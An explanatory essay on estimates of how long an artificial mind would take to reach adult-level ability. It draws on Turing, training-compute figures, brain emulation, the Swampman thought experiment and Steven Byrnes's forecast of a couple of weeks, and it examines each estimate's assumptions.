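# How long an artificial mind would take to reach adult level: the estimates and their assumptions

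## What is being estimated

A human takes about twenty years to grow from a newborn into an adult. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers expect a machine to go from having learned nothing to having the abilities of a competent adult in months or even weeks. Researchers disagree about this *maturation time*, the calendar time a machine takes to get from its starting state to adult-level ability.

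That definition has three parts, the starting state, the end state and the clock, and an estimate means little until its author has specified all of them. The starting state is whatever the system contains before learning begins. An artificial mind might start from random numbers, from a model that has already read much of the internet, or from a scan of a living person's brain. If the scanned person is already an adult, the maturation time could be close to zero. The end state, adult level, can mean either that a mind can do what a competent adult does or only that it can learn to do it, and the two are easily confused. A bright eighteen-year-old can learn surgery, for example, but can't yet perform it. The clock matters because a mind that runs faster than a human brain lives through more time than the calendar shows.

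### Turing's child machine

The idea of raising a machine instead of building it complete goes back at least to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which he asked whether a digital computer could answer typed questions so well that the questioner would take it for a person. He guessed that such a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own pace of a thousand digits of program a day, he estimated, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the contents by hand, provided that they threw nothing away. (Sixty workers at that rate would produce about 1.1 billion digits.) He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

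Turing's alternative came from asking how an adult human mind gets to be the way it is. He identified three components: the mind's initial state (say, at birth), its education, and other experience that wouldn't be called education. An engineer who copies this arrangement only has to program a child's mind and then teach it. Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that having so little mechanism would make it easy to program. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

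That is an assumption about the amount of work, and Turing attached no duration to it. He also noted that the parts of a 1950 computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. If the machine learned that much faster, a twenty-year education would take about a week. Turing did not draw that conclusion, and treated the extra speed as a margin of safety to cover losses elsewhere. One teaching method he suggested was pointing at things and naming them, which a human teacher can do only at human speed. His assumption is therefore compatible with either a week or two decades, depending on whether the machine's speed or the teacher's limits the learning.

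*Child machines* (2017), by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, brings together Turing's other writings on the subject, which come closer to present practice. Turing supposed that an infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine", largely random in its construction, which training then organises. He also hoped for a snowball effect, in which each thing the machine learned would make the next easier. In his one reported attempt at teaching, he trained a simple design with signals for pleasure and pain, and it "learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching". I would not infer much about durations from this, and neither did he. The only programmable computer he had for the purpose was a person following rules with pencil and paper, and he thought the teaching method too unlike a child's schooling for a fair trial.

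### Training runs and their units

Developers of current AI systems do something close to the second half of Turing's plan. Most of these systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, learning algorithms adjust these strengths when the network makes mistakes during training, which improves its performance. The strengths and a few similar learned numbers are the network's *parameters*. A straight line on a graph has two parameters, its slope and its height, while Meta's language model Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion.

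Before any learning, developers usually set the parameters to random values, which is called *random initialisation*. A system in this state is the closest equivalent to a newborn, though a newborn already has some abilities, such as suckling. A randomly initialised language model asked to continue "the cat sat on the" produces gibberish. A *training run* is one continuous process in which a system's parameters change in response to data or experience.

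A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.1, and is the unit for counting the computation in a training run. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs these operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 95 days, an average of about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 3 is 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 17 times as much, over 90 days. OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play a video game, used less than a three-hundredth of GPT-4's computation but took 296 days. Training time therefore depends on the hardware and the way the learning proceeds, as well as the number of operations.

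These figures measure the length of training runs, so they can't be read directly as maturation times. Whether a run ends at adult level depends on the definition of "adult". A run may also cover only part of the model's development. The initial pre-training stage takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developers then refine the model in a further stage before releasing it.

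All these durations are in *wall-clock time*, the time an outside observer's clock measures. *Subjective time* is time as counted inside the mind. Wall-clock time is subjective time divided by the speed-up, so a mind that needs 20 subjective years of experience and runs at 100 times human speed finishes in 73 days. This conversion works well for a hypothetical system that lives through one stream of experience as a person does, but badly for a language model, which trains on many documents at once, and it is not obvious what a year of such a model's life would be.

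### Arrival, research, takeoff and copying

People often confuse maturation time with other durations in the same forecasts. For example, *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) contains several figures, each with its own start and finish. Steven Byrnes studies the safety of brain-like AI, meaning hypothetical systems that would use the same kind of learning algorithm as the human brain. He expects such systems to replace today's language models as the route to superintelligence, which he describes as figuring things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains.

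| Quantity | Starts at | Ends at | Figure in *Foom & Doom 1* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to arrival | 2025 | the new kind of AI exists | "probably 5 to 25 years" |
| Takeoff | the new method still seems irrelevant to human-level AI | superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |
| Maturation time | random initialisation | adult human level | "maybe a couple weeks" |

Byrnes's estimate of "a couple of weeks" belongs to the bottom row, the time needed to raise a mind to adult level once the method is known. It doesn't tell us when superintelligence will arrive, which is the top row. The two can vary almost independently. Somebody could discover the method in 2050 and raise a mind in two weeks, or discover it in 2030 and wait until 2050 for the first adult. Byrnes is also much less sure of the arrival date ("who knows", he adds) than the width of the range suggests.

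Research time is the time spent finding and refining the method, and part of it comes before any mind can start to grow. Turing's scheme included this too. He expected the experimenter to try one child machine after another and keep the better learners, a process he compared to evolution. In Byrnes's forecast, the 5 to 25 years include the search for the method. He estimates that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work remain after the method first does something impressive, which a team of thirty could finish in a year or less.

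In an earlier post, *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes (2021) considered the steps between discovery and a finished mind. He guessed that turning rough research code into polished, industrial-scale training software would take 3 to 6 years, and thought that developers might then need as few as one or two full-length runs. He also thought it plausible that waiting for training would add less than five years to the whole schedule. That figure covers all the runs together, and by "plausible" he meant a probability above about a quarter, so it does not contradict his later guess of two weeks for one run. The total time also depends heavily on the number of runs. Ten attempts, each begun after the last one failed, would take twenty weeks if a mind matures in two weeks and two centuries if it matures in twenty years.

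Takeoff is the period in which AI as a whole, rather than any single mind, passes from roughly human level to far above it. Byrnes starts the period a little earlier, when the method still looks unpromising. The low end of his range is zero because he does not rule out that a single training run will cross the whole distance, perhaps within a week, in which case takeoff happens during one mind's maturation. But when developers improve a system they have already trained, capabilities can rise quickly without anyone waiting for a new mind to mature from random initial weights.

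Finally, copying is fast because it requires no learning. A trained network is a file, and a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Copying produces more adult minds, but it does not shorten the time the first one takes to reach adult level.

### Compute time, serial time and experience time

The duration of an upbringing depends on three things that respond differently to money.

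*Compute time* is the total computation divided by the hardware's speed. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on hardware that delivers 10¹⁸ FLOP/s takes a million seconds, or about 12 days; with ten times the hardware, it takes about 28 hours. Epoch AI finds that training times for the largest language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than roughly nine months are uneconomical, because a developer who waits for better chips and algorithms overtakes one who started early. The length of a present-day run therefore depends partly on how much the developer chooses to spend, so it is a poor guide to the least time the learning could take.

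*Serial time* is the time taken by steps that must happen one after another. Each update to a network's parameters starts from the result of the previous update, so a developer cannot run the thousandth update early on a second machine. Developers can sometimes make fewer, larger updates instead. A comment under Byrnes's 2021 post cites an image-recognition network by Geiping and colleagues that needed 3,000 updates when each used the entire training set, and 117,000 when each used a small batch. At one second per update, that is 50 minutes instead of 32.5 hours. But the larger updates need far more hardware to run at that speed, and even with unlimited hardware the 3,000 updates must still run in sequence.

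*Experience time* is the time it takes to gather experience that nobody can simulate, speed up or share among copies. One example would be time spent with Turing's teacher, who points at things and names them. In his 2021 post, Byrnes considers a more extreme case, a mind that can only learn by controlling a real robot for tens of thousands of hours, handling objects and chatting with people. He thinks this is highly unlikely, since books, videos and virtual environments can supply most of what a mind needs at higher speed. If it were true, 20,000 hours of nonstop practice would take 833 days, however fast the processor.

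A machine can compute while it gathers experience, so the total time is at least as long as the longest component and at most the sum of all three. If the examples above described one mind, it would need 12 days of computation, 32.5 hours of serial steps and 20,000 hours with the robot. It would mature in 833 to 847 days, and ten times as much hardware would save less than two weeks.

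## What counts as an adult-level mind

To calculate a maturation time from computation, serial steps and experience, developers need to know what counts as adult level. The term has two readings, which set different endpoints. Below, a *finished worker* is a mind that can already do adult work, such as running a hospital ward or maintaining a large computer program, and a *learner* is a mind that can learn such work but cannot yet do it.

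### The learner who goes out to work

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued for defining an adult-level mind by its ability to learn in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He thought two terms had led people to expect a mind that would finish training with every skill already in place. The first, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), caught on as a reply to "narrow AI", meaning programs such as the chess machine that could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else. The second, "pre-training", refers to the first stage of a language model's training, in which more training made a model better at more or less everything at once.

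By that standard, Sutskever said, "a human being is not an AGI". A person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and keeps learning. He pictured a successful system as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who doesn't know very much and is sent out to become a programmer or a doctor. Its release would include a period of trial and error on the job. Patel contrasted this with OpenAI's founding charter, which he recalled as defining AGI as a system that can do every job. Sutskever agreed that he was proposing a mind that can *learn* to do every job.

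The choice between the two can change an estimate a great deal, because an estimate for the learner doesn't include job training. Patel guessed in the same conversation that people who join Sutskever's company are probably net productive within six months. The table below adds six months of job training to a human upbringing and to the two-week machine upbringing that Byrnes considers possible.

| Case | Time to become a learner | Time to become a finished worker in one job |
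|---|---|---|
| A person with a 20-year upbringing | 20 years | 20.5 years |
| A machine with a two-week upbringing and job training at human pace | 2 weeks | 28 weeks |
| The same machine, with job training sped up as much as its upbringing | 2 weeks | 2 weeks and about 8 hours |

Job training adds 2.5% to the total for a person but multiplies it by fourteen for the machine in the middle row. So anyone who forecasts a very short upbringing has to define adult level much more carefully than someone who forecasts a long one, and also has to explain how fast the machine can learn a job. That speed probably differs between jobs. A programmer can find out within seconds whether a change works, while a doctor may have to wait weeks to see whether a patient recovers. The later discussion of experience covers how much of that waiting a machine can avoid.

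### Present systems as workers and as learners

A person becomes a learner first and a finished worker later. Current AI systems have not followed that order.

AI systems are close to adult level in some kinds of work. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, which works out to 42 problems. However, these problems have definite answers and were chosen by someone else, while a working mathematician also has to decide what is worth proving.

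AI agents still often need human help with longer research tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that humans still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

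A human intern is mainly a learner, and the employer tolerates early mistakes because the intern will improve. OpenAI's definition covers only the tasks a system can do, so it describes a junior worker who is already trained. Current systems look weaker as learners. Sutskever's central complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he noted that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Patel added that a researcher can teach a junior colleague by showing them code and talking through how to think about a problem, but that teaching a model the same thing takes a purpose-built series of training tasks, each with a result a computer can check.

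Both men were speaking in late 2025, and the mathematics score shows how quickly such judgements can become outdated. But a high score on mathematics problems is weak evidence about learning, since it doesn't show how much practice the system needed. If a machine can be fully trained for work in dozens of fields without being a good learner, a forecaster can't assume that machines will become good learners early and with few resources, and then train for a job, as people do.

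### Uneven abilities

Sutskever gave an example of this strange unevenness. A model may do very well on difficult programming tests, yet when a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it may introduce a second bug while fixing the first. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model brings back the first, and this can repeat indefinitely.

Sutskever suggested two possible reasons why models do better on published tests than in ordinary use. Reinforcement learning, which changes a model's parameters according to a score for each attempt, may make models too narrowly focused. Or developers may design the training tasks with the tests in mind, perhaps without intending to. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel both expected the second student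 to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that current models resemble a more extreme version of the first.

It is hard to say when a model reaches adult level if its abilities mature at different times. Suppose a model reaches adult level in mathematics after three months of training and in writing after five, but can't reliably manage a week-long project until month thirty. Its maturation time is three months if any one adult ability is enough, and thirty if all three are required. Averaging the abilities would give a figure in between, which would depend on how many mathematics tests were included.

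Human adults have uneven abilities too, and a mathematician who can't cook is still an adult. But most jobs combine many tasks, and a worker who fails at one essential task needs supervision, however good the rest of the work is. It therefore makes sense to judge a system meant to do a whole job by the weakest ability the job requires, and how often people have to step in is a better measure of this than its best test score. The drawback is that a single persistent weakness can delay the date when the system counts as adult-level by years, even while it does a great deal of valuable work under supervision.

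Gaps in a learner's knowledge matter less if it can fill them. Sutskever said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that the models make. His standard therefore still requires some reliability at the start, though he didn't say how much.

### Copies

Some artificial minds, most clearly copies, seem to skip childhood altogether. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered what people would owe to such minds in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They noted that an operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a copy of a "fully-fledged mind" of the newest edition, whereas human parents need nine months to produce "a drooling baby". They expected economic pressure to favour frequent replacement, which would leave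 many minds "psychologically mature, chronologically young", with very short lives despite the potential for long ones.

In humans, adult-level ability always comes with years of existence, but an artificial mind could have that ability soon after it begins to exist. Suppose a mind lived through 20 subjective years during a two-week upbringing, and somebody copied it ten minutes ago. The copy has existed for ten minutes and may remember twenty years, but its maturation time is the two weeks it took to form.

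Shulman and Bostrom also noted that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the person who served as the template. There is a new adult only if the copy is a new person, and that person could skip growing up only because the template had already done so. The abilities take two weeks to form in either case.

### Emulated brains

An emulation of a scanned adult would already have the abilities that person developed while growing up. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation must match them by reproducing the brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory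 that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

Only an emulation starts with the abilities a person developed in childhood, whereas a model that learns from a person's outputs has to build its abilities from whatever those outputs contain. Stanford University's planned "digital twin" of the human brain appears to be the second kind. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), researchers plan to spend five years collecting about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each, and will train an AI model on the data. Functional MRI, one of the two imaging methods, can't distinguish individual neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it too coarse for emulation.

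Work on real emulation has got furthest in the fruit fly. In 2024 researchers completed a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which, for the whole brain of an adult female, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model by giving every neuron the same simple equation and setting the strength of each link from the number of contacts. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread through the network to a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They tested the model's predictions on live flies, and some held while others failed, as Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) recounts. (The Russian title asks whether one can run a brain from a map of its connections.)

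In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body that walked, groomed and fed, and described the result as an uploaded fly. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (The Decoder). A larger map, of about 166,700 neurons in a male fly, then set off a wave of amateur projects in which fly brains appeared to play video games (*Fruit fly brain AI is real*, Popular AI, 2026). The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). The network in one game demonstration had been trained heavily on a single music track and made little use of its visual input. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and the skill came from the controller.

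Skipping childhood by copying an adult brain would also be easier with flies than with humans. Mineault explains that fly brains are much alike from one animal to the next, and that their wiring accounts for much of what they do, while learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. A connectome records how many contacts two neurons share, but not the exact strength of each contact or how that strength changes with learning. What a human adult has learned presumably lies largely in these details, so present maps would miss much of what the donor's childhood produced.

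Nobody is close to mapping the connections of a whole human brain. The largest piece imaged in enough detail to show them is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues count about 16,000 identified cells in it, of which people have fully checked 104. The McGovern Institute at MIT cites estimates that a mouse map will take another 10 to 15 years. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), thinks new methods could produce one in about five years for $100 million. He expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, also expects human emulation to be a few decades away.

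Even on Schons's schedule, the first human emulation would probably still have to go through a childhood. He expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the result would be a generic human brain without any person's memories. It is unclear what such a brain could do when first switched on, and it might need schooling.

Learning is the other difficulty. Schons lists the rewiring caused by brain activity as an essential part of an emulation, and no existing model contains every part on his list. Without this rewiring, an otherwise faithful copy of an adult's brain might for a short time do work the adult already knew how to do, but it could never learn.

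An adult-level artificial mind might also be slow. The closest thing to a whole human brain on a computer is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China, which covered 86 billion neurons with guessed connections. It used 14,000 graphics processors, the chips most AI developers use, and ran at 1/120th of biological speed. At that rate, six months of job training would take 60 years.

### Models that start partway

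A developer who adapts an existing model to a new purpose also starts with a partly trained model. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the parameters of a pretrained model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose that three days of fine-tuning turn a general model into a competent legal assistant. The maturation time is three days counted from the pretrained model, or 93 days counted from random parameters if pre-training took 90 days, as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3's training.

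Both figures are correct answers to different questions. A law firm that wants to know how soon it can have its assistant needs the three-day figure, because the pretrained model already exists. Someone who wants to know how long an artificial mind takes to grow up needs the 93-day figure. A reader who concludes from the shorter figure that machines learn law in three days is mistaken, because most of the relevant reading happened during the first 90.

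It is doubtful that pre-training corresponds to childhood at all. Patel offered the first 13 to 18 years of a person's life as one possible comparison, since a child in those years learns how the world works without producing much. Sutskever saw some similarity but thought pre-training has no real human counterpart, mainly because it uses so much more data. The training that follows can also be substantial. Sutskever had gathered from online posts that developers were by then spending more computation on reinforcement learning than on pre-training. If he was right, an estimate that counts only from the end of pre-training leaves out less than half of the computation, though it may still leave out most of the calendar time.

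The fly demonstrations contain the same ambiguity, because a player trained on top of a connectome gets some unknown share of its skill from the added training. One could check this by repeating the training on a network of the same size with random connections. If that network played equally well, the fly's wiring would have contributed nothing. A comparable test for a fine-tuned model would be to give an untrained model the same extra training. In the case of the legal assistant, the resulting model would almost certainly produce nonsense.

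### An adult with no past

A copy, an emulation and a fine-tuned model all owe their abilities to past learning. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an adult whose abilities did not come from learning. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

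Davidson nevertheless denied that Swampman has any thoughts. He argued that the replica can't recognise a friend, because recognising somebody requires having known them before. It makes the sound "house" but never learned the word in circumstances that would connect it to houses, so the sound has no meaning.

On this *historical* theory of mental content, what a thought is about depends partly on how the thinker came to have it. Ruth Millikan had discussed an accidental double of a person in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and reached a similar conclusion on biological grounds. On her account, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and their owners left descendants. Beliefs depend on mechanisms with functions of the same kind. This view is appealing because it explains how a belief can be mistaken: a mechanism that produces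 false beliefs fails to perform its function, just as a heart does when it stops pumping. An organ that came together by chance might pump very well, but it would have no function to fail at, and neither would anything in Swampman's head.

Many philosophers find it hard to accept that Swampman has no thoughts. He goes to the refrigerator when thirsty, just as Davidson would have done, and the natural explanation is that he wants a drink and believes there is one inside. If that explanation works for Davidson, it seems arbitrary to refuse it to a duplicate with the same brain. Defenders of historical theories have several replies. David Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), compared the theory with the discovery that water is H₂O. On his view, the theory is about what beliefs turn out to be in the actual world, so an imaginary creature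 that merely seems to have beliefs is not a counterexample. Daniel Dennett thought the case too far-fetched to carry much weight on either side. A historical theorist can also concede that Swampman starts to acquire thoughts once he has spent some time among houses and friends, so he would still need a short period of development.

The disagreement is about why we attribute content to minds. Swampman's history makes no difference if we talk about beliefs only to predict and explain behaviour. If we also want to judge whether a mind has got something right or wrong, we need a standard, which historical theorists find in the mind's past.

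Adult level is defined by what a mind can do, so Swampman is an adult from the first moment and his maturation time is zero. The computing equivalent would be a random number generator that happened to write out the parameters of a trained model. For a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, stored at 16 bits per parameter, the chance of this is one in 2 to the power of about 6.5 trillion, which is small enough for a forecaster to ignore.

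A copied model differs from Swampman even on a historical theory, because its parameters descend from a training run in which the words occurred in contexts that arguably gave them meaning. Millikan's account depends on copying, since a heart gets its function by descending from other hearts. If the original model has thoughts, there is a good case that its copies do too.

### Formation time and reproduction time

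Only the first artificial mind has to grow up, because the others can be copied from it. A thousand people would each need their own childhood, though they could have them at the same time. At the earlier figure of 13 minutes per transfer, ten rounds of copying would produce 1,024 copies in a little over two hours if every machine that has the model passes it on in each round.

If an artificial mind takes two years to form and is then made into a thousand copies, there are no adult minds until the two years are over, when all thousand become available. Dividing two years by a thousand copies gives about 17.5 hours each. That average may be useful for accounting, but it is not the time needed to produce an adult mind.

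*Formation time* is how long the first mind takes to mature. *Reproduction time* is how long it takes to get from that mind to many, and it depends mostly on hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expected that digital minds could multiply exponentially until other constraints stopped them. For emulated brains, the supply of chips might stop that growth quickly. Schons estimates that running one human-scale simulation today would take about 20,000 GPUs even with the simplest neuron models, so a thousand simulations would need 20 million. Faster learning would not reduce that number, and more chips would not necessarily help the first mind mature sooner.

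Forecasts of when the first adult-level mind will appear and when such minds will be widespread can differ widely. A mind that takes twenty years to form and a day to copy would not affect the labour market for two decades, but could then fill many jobs within a week if enough hardware were available. A mind that forms in two weeks but needs a new data centre for each copy would arrive early and spread slowly.

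If an artificial mind is copied at the level of an untrained fifteen-year-old, each copy still has to learn its job. The developer can avoid most of this repetition by training one learner as a surgeon and copying the surgeon, which adds one period of job training for each occupation. But a copy has only what an earlier mind has learned, and a mind with a new design that can't use the old parameters has to be formed from scratch.

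## The forecast of a few weeks and its premises

For more than half a century, researchers have forecast that a machine could gain its abilities within months or weeks. The forecasts have different starting and end points, and of those below, only Steven Byrnes's cover the whole period from an untrained system to adult level.

### Minsky in 1970

The best-known early example is in Darrach (1970), *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The article quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as predicting that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then "educate itself with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and have powers beyond calculation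 a few months after that.

Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, and there are some reasons to distrust the wording. Darrach calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and writes that he got gooseflesh when he felt that the robot was thinking the same thing as he was. Minsky had also given a much longer schedule in 1967, when he said that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation", as American Heritage (2001) recalls. By 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. But Darrach also says that he checked the forecast with other researchers. Many thought the dates too early, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply, but by his account they all expected such a machine. So the expectation was common in the field even if Darrach misquoted Minsky.

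The three to eight years in the remark are the time until a machine as capable as an average adult arrives. The months begin only then, so the remark doesn't estimate how long a machine would take to mature. In 1970 nobody had a machine that could educate itself. According to Darrach, no program could yet learn by browsing through a book, and Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. The average-level machine didn't appear by the predicted dates, so nobody could test the forecast of rapid self-education.

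### From 140 days to a couple of weeks

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes worked out what would follow from four assumptions, which he said he didn't exactly believe. They were that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm, that this algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, that people could understand it, though nobody does yet, and that somebody will eventually find it. On this basis he estimated that a training run covering 30 subjective years might take about 140 days, roughly 80 times faster than real time, by scaling up from AlphaStar, DeepMind's system that plays the video game StarCraft II. He expected more money and another decade or two of technical progress to shorten the run further. He also discussed a comparison between supercomputers and brains that implied decades of training, and gave reasons for thinking it too pessimistic.

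By 2025 Byrnes had lowered his estimate to "maybe a couple weeks", and he no longer argued from assumptions he only half believed. In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 1*, he bases the number on an assumed speed-up of 100 times or more over a human childhood, from three sources: a machine can take each step faster than a brain can, do more steps at once, and avoid some of the inefficiencies of human learning. Doing more at once includes *parallel experience*, in which several copies of a mind learn different things and merge the results. He doesn't say how much each source contributes. He adds that training on a single consumer graphics processor (GPU) might take many months, but he expects researchers to use at least "ten H100s or whatever" (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip).

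A hundredfold speed-up shortens 20 years to 73 days. Shortening it to two weeks requires a speed-up of about 520 times, so "or more" in the footnote has to mean about five times the hundredfold figure.

Byrnes also argues that developers won't accept slow runs, because they could spend a few months speeding up the software and then do the same training much faster. For example, if three months of engineering cut a twelve-month run to two months, the developer would finish in five months. This is a good reason to expect runs to be about as short as engineering can make them, but it provides no estimate of how short that is.

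By "adult" he means a learner, a system that could work out what it needed to know but wouldn't already know everything. His example is a large group of very fast, very able minds that have never come across cryptocurrency. Asked about it, they might spend a day reading and experimenting, which would be months or years of subjective time, and become experts.

### Rapid capability gain

Minsky's supposed sequence is an early version of what AI safety researchers call *rapid capability gain*, or informally "foom", an idea most associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the typical scenario, as Byrnes describes it, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computation. Through *recursive self-improvement*, the system improves its own design, becomes better at AI research as a result, and repeats the cycle. Yudkowsky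 believed the cycle would be fast partly because he considered human brains very inefficient and human institutions even more so, which would leave a machine plenty of room to do better.

Byrnes expects a similar jump without the cycle. He explains the difference with a formula from Nick Bostrom, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of making progress. If AI systems multiply research effort a hundredfold while difficulty rises tenfold, progress becomes ten times faster. This is roughly how people who expect today's language models to lead to superintelligence arrive at a fast takeoff. Progress also becomes ten times faster if effort stays constant and difficulty drops to a tenth. Byrnes expects this second case because he thinks a new and better learning algorithm would make everything after its discovery easy.

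Byrnes doubts that language models can make the jump because they learn mainly by imitating human text, which gives them abilities quickly but limits them to roughly what humans already know. By contrast, a person who hears something puzzling says "huh?" instead of learning to repeat it. Byrnes also cites deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy and created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language. A brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from nothing, and if it could reach human level that way, he sees no reason for it to stop there.

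Byrnes draws a comparison with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, and getting it from there to far above any human takes very little more. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, needed only about 25 hours of one training run to go from roughly the strength of the thousandth-best human Go player to somewhat better than the best. But he thinks progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman takes about 30 to 300 times more computation. If a brain-like mind reached a skilled adult's level in two weeks and needed the same multiples, it would take between 14 months and 11.5 years to become strongly superhuman on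 the same hardware. A developer could shorten that by adding chips, provided the algorithm could use them. So the comparison supports Byrnes's view that nothing special happens at human level, but it doesn't show that going far beyond that level takes little more work.

None of this changes the time to adult level, which ends before the further improvement begins. A mind could mature in two weeks and then improve slowly, or take twenty years to mature and then improve very fast.

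### The premises

Byrnes's estimate rests on five claims.

- P1: The length of a human childhood is no lower bound. Byrnes notes that chips run about ten million times faster than brains, and that even the smartest fifteen-year-olds, who program better than most adults, haven't spent every minute of their lives learning efficiently.
- P2: The computation is small. A chip doesn't have to imitate neurons if it can run the brain's learning algorithm directly, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers without simulating the transistors of a pocket calculator.
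- P3: The computation can run in parallel. The brain consists of slow parts working side by side, so its algorithm must divide up well. Even if engineers were 100,000 times worse at dividing it than the brain is, Byrnes calculates, the chips' speed would still leave a hundredfold gain.
- P4: Developers can supply experience quickly. Byrnes would leave practice in the real world to the very end. People who grew up in the real world adapt quickly to virtual reality, and he expects a mind raised mostly on virtual experience to manage the reverse.
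- P5: Few full-length runs are necessary. Byrnes believes that OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model at full size only once, after choosing the settings from smaller experiments.

The forecast that a single run would take a couple of weeks depends on premises P1 to P4. P1 only removes an objection, so the time saved has to come from P2 to P4. P5 concerns how long a developer would have to wait for the first adult mind if some runs failed. All five premises assume that the algorithm exists and that somebody finds it, which is disputed in the objections below.

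### Whether the figures agree

Byrnes gives four figures relevant to P2 and P3. He thinks a mind as capable and as fast as a human could run on something like one gaming GPU, and could even train from scratch on one. He expects the training to take 1,000 times less computation than developers were using for language models in 2022. His reference is GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The other two figures are the couple of weeks and the many months on a single consumer GPU.

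To compare them, I assume that a gaming GPU delivers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an H100 delivers 10¹⁵. These round numbers are near the chips' peak speeds, and they aren't Byrnes's. In the table, I also take a childhood to be 20 years and "many months" to be ten months.

| Starting figure | Computation (FLOP) | Time on one gaming GPU | Time on ten H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years of life at human speed on one gaming GPU | 6.3 × 10²² | 20 years | 73 days |
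| 1,000 times less than GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² | 6.3 years | 23 days |
| Two weeks on ten H100s | 1.2 × 10²² | 3.8 years | 14 days |
| Ten months on one gaming GPU | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 10 months | 3 days |

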